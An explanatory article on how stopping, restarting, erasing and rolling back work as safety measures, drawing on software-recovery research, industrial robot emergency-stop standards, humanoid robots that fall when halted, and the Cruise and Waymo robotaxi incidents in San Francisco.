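# Shutdown, reset and memory wipe as safety mechanisms in robots and AI systems

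## What stopping, restarting and erasing each do

An operator can respond to unwanted behaviour in a robot or an AI system by halting the system, switching it off, restarting it, erasing what it has stored, or restoring an earlier version. Manufacturers build these functions into factory robots, cars, spacecraft and chatbots, and legislators have proposed making some of them compulsory. Each function clears some kinds of fault but not others, so its value as a safeguard depends on where the fault is.

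A warehouse robot's stored map might show open floor where there is a staircase. The robot plans a route over the staircase and rolls towards the top step. A worker cuts the power and the robot stops. When the power comes back, the robot loads the same map from disk, plans the same route and heads for the stairs again. Cutting the power only stops the robot and clears its working memory, so it doesn't correct the map on the disk.

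### Five actions and what they clear

A *stop* ends an action or a motion. A robot's wheels halt, but its computer may stay on with a bad route still in memory. Standards for industrial machines sort stops into categories by what happens to the power. A *shutdown* ends the running of the whole system, either by command or by cutting the power. It clears working memory, which holds a program's calculations while it runs, but disks and flash chips keep their contents. A *hard reset* is a forced restart. It clears working memory and restarts the software from the same stored data, so a robot with a bad map in storage still has it afterward.

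The remaining two actions change what is stored. A *memory wipe* erases data that would survive a restart. It would remove the false floor from the robot's map, but also every correct entry, so somebody would have to survey the building again. A *rollback* replaces the current software, settings or model with an earlier saved version. If that version includes the map, restoring last month's copy would remove the false floor, provided the error is less than a month old.

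Whatever survives a restart is *persistent state*. The robot's map is one kind. An AI model has a different kind, its *weights*, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a neural network behaves. An *agent*, an AI model connected to software that lets it act through tools, accounts and networks, often has saved notes as well. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, also counts task lists, permissions, login credentials and open commitments as persistent state. The text that a model is currently working on, its context window, is closer to working memory and empties between sessions.

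| Where the fault sits | Stop | Shutdown | Hard reset | Memory wipe | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Leaves it | Clears it | Clears it | Leaves it until the next restart | Clears it if the system restarts from the saved version |
| Stored data (maps, files, notes) | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Clears it, if the wipe reaches every copy | Clears it only if the saved version includes these data and predates the fault |
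| Settings | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Clears it only if the wipe covers settings | Clears it, if the saved version predates the fault |
| Model weights | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it; the same weights load again | Leaves it, unless the wipe deletes the model | Clears it, if an earlier model lacks the fault |
| Hardware | Leaves it | Leaves a lasting defect | Leaves a lasting defect; a passing one may vanish | Leaves it | Leaves it |
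| Effects already produced in the world | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |

Several cells in the table apply only under a condition, and the "every copy" condition in the wipe column is harder to meet than it looks. Ding and colleagues describe memory tools for agents in which a user can delete a record, but a summary the software wrote from it earlier remains and still affects what the agent does. Removing information from a model's weights is harder still, because nobody can delete a fact from them the way one deletes a row from a database. This is why *unlearning*, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, is a separate research field.

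Rollback depends on the quality of the saved state. As Chandra and Chen (2002) explain in *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, a recovery system has to save a program's state periodically so that it can restart from an earlier point, and a save made after a fault occurs preserves the fault. They measured how often this happens and found that general-purpose saving worked well against faults in the operating system but badly against faults in the application itself, because saving often corrupted the state from which recovery would have to start. For AI agents, *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates restoring a saved state from deciding whether that state is still fit for use. By its criterion, restoring a version that the operator's policy had ruled out is a mistake even if a later repair succeeds.

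No operation inside an agent can repair an irreversible effect outside it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve systems that save and restore agents. Some restore only the agent's conversation and its progress through a task. Others restore the project files, and the most thorough restore a whole virtual computer with its running programs. None of these covers a payment or an email, which is in somebody else's bank or inbox. Ding and colleagues found that 27 of their 435 works offered any form of rollback. That figure counts both reverting a stored fact, which is easy, and undoing outside effects, which is rarer still.

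### Why a restart so often works

Restarting works remarkably often, even though it leaves five of the six rows of the table largely unchanged. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, offered an explanation from his work at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. Testing tends to catch the bugs that occur every time. Those that survive months of use need a rare coincidence to trigger them, such as full storage or two processes requesting the same resource in an unlucky order. When the program's state is cleared and it tries again, the coincidence has usually passed.

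Gray tested the idea on the error logs of one program, a spooler (software that queues output for printers), from several dozen systems. When one process hit a fault, it stopped and a duplicate process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, 131 did not recur. The sample was narrow, since it covered only one mature program, whose processes checked their own data and halted at the first error. Gray also cites a study of an IBM mainframe system in which recovery routines kept the system running in 76 per cent of the cases they handled. Newer software has more bugs that recur on every run, and a restart does not fix those. The robot's map is a problem of this kind, since it produces the same route every time.

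The more general reason is that a reboot returns software to its start state, which Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues describe in *Microreboot* as "often its best understood and best tested state". Developers start a program many times while writing it, but far fewer of them have seen it after forty days of continuous running, when some of its memory may be lost to leaks and the rest may hold stale data. A restart replaces that unfamiliar state with the familiar one, even when nobody knows what went wrong.

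Designers can also make a restart work without help from the faulty program. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed building internet services so that the only way to stop a component is to crash it and the only way to start it is to run its recovery procedure. The off switch is outside the component and uses none of its code, as when someone cuts power to the machine. Recovery code then runs at every start, so its bugs are more likely to be found than in most programs, where it seldom runs. Crashing did not slow the restart in their admittedly casual comparison, in which Windows XP took 48 seconds to restart after a crash and 61 after an orderly shutdown.

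Crash-only design requires a program to keep all important lasting data outside itself, in dedicated stores such as databases. This makes a sudden restart harmless, but because the stored data is designed to survive a restart, any fault in it survives too.

Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested which faults a restart can fix. They planted 26 kinds of fault in an auction website, one at a time, and restarted progressively larger parts of it until users saw no more errors. Restarting a single small component was enough to fix deadlocks, endless loops and memory leaks within the application, and it took about half a second, compared with 19 seconds for the whole server process. Impossible values, such as a user number higher than any in existence, generally caused a visible error and disappeared after the restart. Some planted values were valid but wrong, such as the swapped numbers of two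 users. In four of the five places where the researchers planted these, the restart got the website working again but left errors in the database that could need repair by hand. The researchers call it "resuscitation" when a system serves requests again and "recovery" when its data are also correct, a difference that an operator can't see by checking only whether the system is running.

Figures from Microsoft show the same pattern. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incidents there from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers ended 15.2 per cent of the severe ones by rolling back software or settings and only 3.1 per cent by restarting or rebuilding a component. The 3.1 per cent understates what restarts achieve, because Microsoft's automatic tools resolve some problems before customers notice them, probably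 including those that a restart easily fixes. But wrong settings caused 24.5 per cent of the severe incidents and bugs in the code another 21.5 per cent, and both remain after a restart.

### Four terms from safety engineering

A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. Standing still with the motors off is usually a safe state for the warehouse robot, but switching off a drone's motors in mid-air is not safe. Programmers have a related rule, "fail fast", under which software halts when it encounters a fault it cannot interpret. A database specialist quoted in ACM Queue compares this to the medical principle of doing no harm, and adds that recovery then relies on carefully maintained redundancy. Halting may also cause harm if there is no spare to take over.

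A *watchdog timer* is a circuit or program that forces a reset when its countdown runs out. The main software must restart the countdown at regular intervals, so the timer resets the system if the software hangs. But if the software is still running and steering a robot towards a staircase, it restarts the countdown on schedule and the watchdog does not trigger a reset. Candea and Fox therefore suggest adding counters that record whether a component is making progress, preferably outside the component, because counters inside it are less trustworthy.

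In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Gray's example is a pair of processors that execute the same instructions in lockstep. If one processor breaks, the other continues, but a programming bug brings both down in the same way. A stop button has this weakness if its signal passes through the computer it is supposed to stop.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Because the claim is limited to that use, evidence that a reset works on a robot in an empty warehouse does not show that it works on the same robot in a hospital corridor.

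### Six conditions for a reset that removes the danger

A safety case that leans on a reset has to show that six things hold, roughly in the order in which events unfold.

1. Someone or something notices the fault in time. In the Microsoft data, people reported 38.3 per cent of the generative-AI incidents before any automatic monitor did, against 13.7 per cent for other cloud services, and Chen and colleagues found that incidents reported by people took longer to resolve.
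2. Someone or something gives the order. A watchdog acts without a human decision, while a stop button needs a person who is present and willing to press it.
3. The order reaches every running part. Parts of a system can depend on each other in ways that make a partial restart useless: on the auction website, five linked components had to restart as a group whenever one of them failed.
4. The state to which the order leads is safe.
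5. The reset clears the place where the fault sits. The table above gives the possibilities, and the warehouse worker's power cut failed here.
6. The system restarts only once someone has dealt with the cause. The auction website's recovery software began with the smallest restart and worked upwards, but when a failure kept coming back it called a human administrator, so as not to reboot for ever.

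Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. Candea and Fox recommend restarting a component on mere suspicion of failure, which helps with the first two conditions but makes the sixth harder to meet. This trade-off is worthwhile on a website because needlessly restarting a small component causes little disruption. In the experiment by Candea and colleagues, such restarts lost 78 user requests on average, compared with 3,917 for restarts of the whole server process. A machine that is carrying a load or moving among people cannot be restarted with so little disruption, and a false alarm can put it into a state that fails the fourth condition.

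## The emergency stop of an industrial robot

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that welds, stacks or assembles parts inside a closed-off area called a cell. Its emergency stop is a red button that a worker presses when the arm does something it shouldn't. The button halts the arm but normally leaves the controller running.

The standard ISO 13850 (International Organization for Standardization, 2015) requires that a single human action trigger the emergency stop and that the stop override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode. It also requires a design in which nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the stop. The designer therefore has to make sure in advance that a stop at any point in the robot's cycle creates no new danger. For example, a magnetic gripper may have to stay powered so that it doesn't drop what it is holding.

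### From the button to the brakes

The emergency stop button has two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Current flows through both until someone presses the button, which opens the contacts and interrupts the current, stopping the robot. A cut cable or loose terminal also interrupts the current, so these faults stop the robot instead of disabling the button without anyone noticing.

A switch's contacts can weld together if too much current passes through them. In an ordinary switch, a spring pulls the contacts apart, but it may be too weak to break the weld. In an emergency stop button, a rigid link carries the force of the hand directly to the contacts and breaks the weld. Engineers call this positive or direct opening, and the documentation of PLCnext, an industrial control platform, lists it among the requirements of ISO 13850.

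The two circuits, or channels, lead to a safety controller, a computer built to detect its own faults. If one contact sticks, the other still opens, and the controller stops the robot on that signal alone. It also detects that the channels differ and can block a restart until somebody repairs the fault. A short circuit between the two cables is harder to detect, because current from one channel can leak into the other and make an open contact look closed. Controllers can check for this by sending a different pattern of brief test pulses down each cable. The ready-made emergency-stop software in the PLCnext documentation does not include that check, so the engineer who builds the cell has to add it. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* contains the same warning.

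Next the controller disables the motors. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe a reference design by their employer, Siemens, in which the controller opens two contactors (heavy, electrically operated switches) and checks that both have responded. Either one can cut the power on its own. A motor drive can also disable its motor electronically, with a function called *safe torque off*. The drive blocks the pulses that switch its power transistors, so the motor produces no torque even if the supply is still live.

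A motor without torque cannot hold up an arm, so robot joints commonly have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open and that close when power is lost. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop even after its compressed air has been safely shut down.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Each has a matching function in the drives.

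| Stop category | Drive function | What happens to the power | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | It goes at once, and friction and brakes stop the arm | Light or slow arms; faults in the drive itself |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | The drives slow the arm, then lose power | Heavy or fast arms |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | The drives slow the arm and hold it still with power on | Short interruptions of normal work |

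A Category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts because it can cut the power even if the drive has failed. But the arm leaves its programmed path while the brakes absorb its momentum, and with a heavy load it can take longer to stop than it would under power. Category 1 uses the motors to slow the arm, which usually makes the stop shorter and more predictable. This requires a working drive, so designers add a timer or a speed monitor that cuts the power even if the arm has not slowed as planned.

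Category 2 suits brief interruptions, such as when a worker steps in to load a part. The arm holds its position under power while a monitoring function checks for movement, and work can resume quickly. ISO 13850 does not allow category 2 for an emergency stop, because the emergency might be a fault in the drive, which stays powered. The settings in Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page of the manual for the South Korean company's P series of robot arms, follow this rule. The emergency stop can use STO or SS1, with SS1 as the default. The *protective stop*, which a light curtain or a pressure-sensitive mat triggers when somebody comes too close, can also use SS2.

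### How often the stop itself fails

A *dangerous failure* leaves a safety function unable to act when needed. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, engineers express the risk as the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, or PFH<sub>D</sub>, and sort the results into performance levels from a, the weakest, to e. Level c allows fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, level d fewer than 10⁻⁶ and level e fewer than 10⁻⁷. The level also depends on how the circuit is built. In a Category 3 architecture, which is unrelated to the stop categories, no single fault disables the function. A Category 4 architecture must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

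Doosan Robotics gives 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop, with performance level e and Category 4. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

2.87 × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

That is about 1 in 4,000 per year of continuous operation. A company that ran a thousand such robots day and night could expect one of their emergency stops to fail dangerously about every four years. Somebody could be harmed only if an emergency also occurred before anyone discovered the failure.

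The protective stop on the same robots has a dangerous failure rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about a 1 in 640 chance per year. Doosan Robotics gives a rate of 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for its A series, or about 1 in 290 per year. Both reach performance level d.

On these Doosan robots, the emergency stop is more reliable than the protective stop, although people rely on the protective stop every time they walk up to the arm. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a supplier of machine-safety software, the newest robot standard by default requires performance level c for the emergency stop and the stricter level d for the protective stop. Doosan's figures satisfy both. Level c would permit a dangerous failure rate of up to about 1 in 38 a year, which is tolerable only if other safeguards provide most of the protection. ISO 13850 accordingly classes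 the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for guards. Leuze ranks it below technical safeguards because a person has to trigger it.

These rates are calculated from component data and are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. For the Siemens reference design, Ding, Cui and colleagues list 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour for the button and its wiring under ISO 13849-1, and 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller with its input and output modules. Under IEC 62061, a parallel standard, their figure for the same button and wiring is 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a seventh of the ISO figure.

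The claimed reliability also depends heavily on an assumption about common-cause failures. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a chance of about 1 in 1,100 in a year. If the channels fail independently and nobody repairs them in between, the chance that both fail within the same year is about 1 in 1.3 million. But if one failure in ten hits both channels together, for example because of heat or a shared wiring mistake, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. The IEC 62061 calculation in the Siemens example assumes this one-in-ten share. ISO 13849-1 addresses common-cause failures with a checklist on which a design must score at least 65 points. The claimed reliability therefore depends partly on an engineer's judgement about how separate the channels are.

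The calculation covers only the equipment, from the moment the button moves until the motors lose their torque. If a worker needs one second to notice the danger and reach the button, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels another 2 metres in that time. At the reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second, the maximum the robot standard allows in its reduced-speed function, the arm travels 25 centimetres.

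The button may also be in the wrong place. Doosan puts one on the teach pendant, the handheld unit for programming the robot, and lets the company that installs the robot decide whether the risks call for more. A worker whose arm is caught on the far side of the cell cannot reach a pendant hanging by the gate. Each button also has a *span of control*, the part of the installation that it stops, so the nearest button may work correctly and stop only the conveyor belt. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of ISO 13850, notes that these spans may overlap but people must be able to identify them at the button.

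A wrong design assumption is the hardest of these to foresee. If the engineer set the braking time for a 5-kilogram part and the factory now handles 15-kilogram parts, the arm may still be moving when the drives lose power. No component has failed, and the figure of 1 in 4,000 is unchanged.

### Resetting without restarting

When a worker walks through a light curtain into the cell, the robot stops. Once the worker is inside, nothing blocks the beams, so the sensor signals that the way is clear. If the robot resumed on that signal, it would start moving with the worker beside it.

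ISO 13849-1 requires a manual reset where the risk assessment calls for one. The reset must be a separate, deliberate action, and it can take effect only when all safety functions and safeguards are working. It must not set anything in motion and only allows the controller to accept a separate start command. The reset button should be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside.

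PLCnext has a software block that performs the reset on the falling edge, when the signal drops because the person releases the reset button. A button that is taped down or jammed produces no falling edge, so it cannot keep resetting the system.

The red emergency stop button latches when pressed, and under ISO 13850, releasing it resets the function. Until then, no start command may affect the machinery that the button stopped, and the release itself must not start the machine. Under the standard, an emergency stop also does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. A mechanic who presses the button and climbs into the cell is relying on nobody else releasing it and pressing start. Before working there, the mechanic has to disconnect the energy supply and lock it off.

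Doosan allows a less strict restart after a protective stop. If the tip of the robot is inside a zone set up for working alongside people, and the installer has enabled a function called Nudge, the user can push the arm to make it resume. The push acts as both reset and start. It is easier to push the arm by accident than to press a button and then give a start command, so the option makes sense only where contact with the moving arm could not injure anyone.

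Under the reset rule, a person decides whether to restart the arm but doesn't have to find out what went wrong, so the arm may repeat the same bad movement. The rules for emergency stops thoroughly cover two of the six conditions for a reset that removes the danger, namely that the order reaches the machine and that the machine has a safe state, but they leave the diagnosis to the factory.

### What the 2025 revision changed

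ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as a product, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. According to the foreword to Part 1, the main changes include additional design requirements, clearer functional safety rules and cybersecurity requirements (ISO, 2025). Both parts also now include material on robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

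The largest change for stop functions is in the required performance levels. The 2011 edition required level d with a Category 3 architecture for nearly all safety functions. Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot installation and gives each a default level, according to IBF Solutions. A designer can depart from the default only after a more thorough, documented risk assessment. Part 1 also creates a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, for which level b is usually enough.

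The new standard also calls for a *normal stop* as a safety function separate from the emergency and protective stops. It lets someone halt the robot at the end of a shift without the gripper releasing its load. IBF Solutions says the function should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which workers use when it is the most convenient way to halt the machine.

One might expect the harm of such misuse to be wear, and the standard method allows a rough check. For a part that wears with use, such as a contactor, the mean time to a dangerous failure is

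MTTF<sub>D</sub> = B<sub>10D</sub> ÷ (0.1 × n)

where B<sub>10D</sub> is the number of operations after which a tenth of the parts have failed dangerously and n is the number of operations a year. Take a contactor with a B<sub>10D</sub> of one million that switches 1,000 times a year. Its mean time to a dangerous failure is 10,000 years. If workers also hit the emergency stop at the end of three shifts every day, n rises to about 2,100 and the result falls to about 4,800 years, which is still ample. Wear on the contactors is therefore a weak argument for the normal stop. Loads that fall when the power goes are a better one. Habit may matter as well, since people who release and reset the red button three times a day have less reason to pause and ask why somebody pressed it.

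Regional standards and rules quickly incorporated the revision. *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (Wiley Industry News, September 2025) reported the publication of the American version. On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as standards manufacturers can follow to show that they meet its machinery law.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

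A two-legged robot falls if somebody cuts its power in mid-stride, because it stands only while a computer corrects its balance many times a second. The assumption made so far, that a robot without power is harmless once its brakes have closed, therefore doesn't hold for it. Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026. Makers told the newspaper that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, though one had kicked a small child during a performance in China. Few humanoids work near people so far, so the lack of known serious injuries is weak evidence that they are safe.

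Ding, Cui and colleagues call the problem the "fail-passive gap", after the assumption that a machine fails safely when it goes passive. They built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that carried a one-inch cube between two stations. The outer part of the safety chain was conventional, with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller, but they deliberately left out the contactors. Instead, the controller sends a wireless message that makes the robot halt and stay standing. If the connection breaks, a watchdog timer runs out and the robot also halts. An operator has to acknowledge every stop before work resumes.

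The weakest part of the chain is the computer inside the robot that receives the stop message. It has no safety rating, and it passes the order to the same software that keeps the robot upright. If that software fails, so does the stop. Ding, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the chain has no failure rate and therefore no performance level. They tentatively compare their stop to Category 1. But a robot that goes on balancing keeps its power on, as in Category 2, which ISO 13850 rules out for emergency stops. They leave the classification open until someone establishes whether and when the power is cut.

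Other researchers have tried to make the stop more dependable. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. Because someone may press the button at any moment, the robot must always stay within the range of postures and speeds from which the fallback works. A neural network monitor learns where that range ends. The paper presents this as fail-safe operation that meets industrial requirements. Ding, Cui and colleagues object that such a monitor gives a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee.

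Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, accept that some stops will fail and teach the robot to recognise them. When the stop command comes, one network estimates the probability that the robot can halt without falling. A second calculates a danger value V, working backwards from the next moment to the present one:

V(now) = max(g, min(l, V(next)))

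g is high when the body is low or badly tilted, and l stays above zero while the robot is moving. V is therefore low only if the robot can come to rest before it topples. The robot attempts the stop if the probability is at least 0.90 and V is at most −0.34 in each of the most recent readings. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, so they resist movement while it goes down.

The researchers tested the stop controller in simulation on 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, and it brought the robot to a standstill in 96.4 per cent of them. The success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the robot could recover from speeds up to around 2 to 3 metres per second. In a separate simulation, they gave the stop command close to the riskiest moment of 59 movements, ten times each. The network's danger value evidently distinguishes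 hard stops from easy ones, since the stop failed in 9 of 510 attempts for movements with a peak value of 0.6 or less and in all 30 attempts for those with a peak above 1.0.

Long and colleagues report that the check wrongly approved 3.89 per cent of the stops that were going to fail, and that 99.78 per cent of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the same 179,650 starts, the check must have been cautious enough to reject about a third of the stops that would have worked, sending those robots into a controlled fall unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is standing next to the robot. The 3.6 per cent of stops that failed cannot be compared with Doosan's hourly rate, since one counts failures per attempt and the other counts equipment failures over time. Many of the starting positions were also more athletic than factory work requires, but an emergency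 stop that left the robot on the floor once in every 28 presses would still be hard to defend in a busy aisle.

Manufacturers have found more mechanical solutions. David Reger, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like a building under demolition. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom. This robot can lose power without falling over, so the older stopping methods can be used on it.

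No published standard covers industrial robots that fall over without active control, whether they move on legs or on wheels. BSI, the British standards body, explains in a notice on the proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover these robots. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage with further rounds of comment and voting to come. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, and that Carole Franklin of the American Association for Advancing Automation expected publication around May 2028.

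*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technique. That would allow both a balanced halt and a controlled collapse, but manufacturers would still have to show how often each one fails. For now, some manufacturers keep their robots away from people. At a car-parts factory, humanoids from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage.

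## Driverless cars that stop in the wrong place

A driverless car that loses power stops wherever it happens to be, which may be a junction or the middle lane of a fast road. It won't fall over, as a humanoid robot might, but unlike a factory robot, it has no fence around it, and other traffic has to get past.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it must reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, published by the engineering society SAE International. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is an overstatement, since the definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest available.

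The simplest way to reach this state is to brake and stay in the lane. That requires little more than working brakes, but it leaves an obstacle in the road. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must still be able to steer and recognise a free space at the kerb. Driving on to a car park or the next exit gives the best stopping place, but it requires nearly everything on the car to work after something has apparently failed. The stop categories for factory robots involve the same trade-off, because a more controlled stop depends on more equipment.

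The car's own software usually triggers the stop, for example after a collision or when it cannot interpret a scene. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop and request remote help when unsure. The operating company can also order a whole fleet off the road.

Remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, answer questions that a car sends, such as whether it may cross a junction, but the software still does the driving. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a second-hand summary, puts their number at about 70, split between the United States and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or at least 36 for each assistant. This level of staffing is enough as long as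 the cars need help at different times.

Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. According to Blasting News, US accident investigators reported that one assistant told a Waymo car to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. If advice doesn't get a stopped car moving, somebody has to go to it and move it.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, commissioned two investigations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman combined the timelines from both reports, and he advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

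On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
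| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
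| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a restricted driving mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Instead, it sped up slightly. Once the brakes came on, the car stopped quickly, but it stood still for only a twentieth of a second.

Cruise's software was meant to pull the car over after a side impact, to clear the road, but to keep it where it was after running somebody over. To tell the two apart, the software relied on what it had tracked just before the impact, when the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. It classed the collision as a side impact. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified them as parts of a person. Cruise confirmed in its recall report to NHTSA, the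 US road-safety regulator, that misclassifying the collision made the car pull over instead of staying put.

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It might have continued for as much as 100 feet (30 metres), but her body held it back until a front wheel spun. Without any information about a person, the software treated the spinning wheel as a loss of traction and slowed the car, which limited her injuries.

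Three of the six conditions for a reset to remove the danger were not met. The software detected a collision but misclassified it, so it didn't detect the actual danger in time. The car was pulling over to park at the kerb, which is normally safe but was not with a person under the car. It also moved off before anybody had found out what it had hit. The commands reached the brakes and the motor, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure. A calculation of dangerous failures per hour, like the one for a factory robot's emergency stop, would not have revealed this risk.

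Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had video and sound within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for such staff before it moves. He reconstructs one crash and does not compare outcomes across many, but his argument is persuasive because waiting a few seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit would do little harm, and the staff later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet.

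Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the car to clear the lane so soon partly because earlier stoppages had drawn criticism. Less than two months before, a line of Cruise cars had come to a standstill in the North Beach district, and the city had complained repeatedly about blocked streets and obstructed fire crews.

Cruise kept the rest of its fleet on the road after the crash, although the other cars could have made the same mistake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, according to NHTSA. It wrote a software update to correct the cars' response and, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, installed it on its supervised test cars. The company later closed its robotaxi business.

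### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble in the same city by waiting for a human reply before moving. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software first sends remote staff a request for confirmation, and the car stays where it is until they reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

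In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how the backlog developed. The first lights failed at around noon, and for several hours the cars had little difficulty. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

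Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company says that some of these had ordinary causes such as congestion. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest, and the city's transport authority, SFCTA, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted, which matters more than how they ended when a car is blocking a fire engine.

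A made-up example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes half a minute, so that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request after every 100 minutes of driving. This adds up to 8 a minute, and replies come almost at once. During a power cut, each car sends one after every 10 minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, that would be 80 a minute, twice what the staff can answer. Cars that are already waiting send no further requests, so the queue settles when

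800 ÷ (10 + wait in minutes) = 40

The wait is then 10 minutes, and half the fleet is stopped at any moment. If each car needed help only once every 25 minutes, the fleet would send at most 32 requests a minute, and most of the waiting would disappear.

No car in this example has broken down, and each follows a rule that would be sensible if it were the only one in difficulty. The power cut is the common cause of their stopping. In San Francisco it also affected Waymo's own buildings, and for that reason alone the company had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult when remote assistance handles each car separately.

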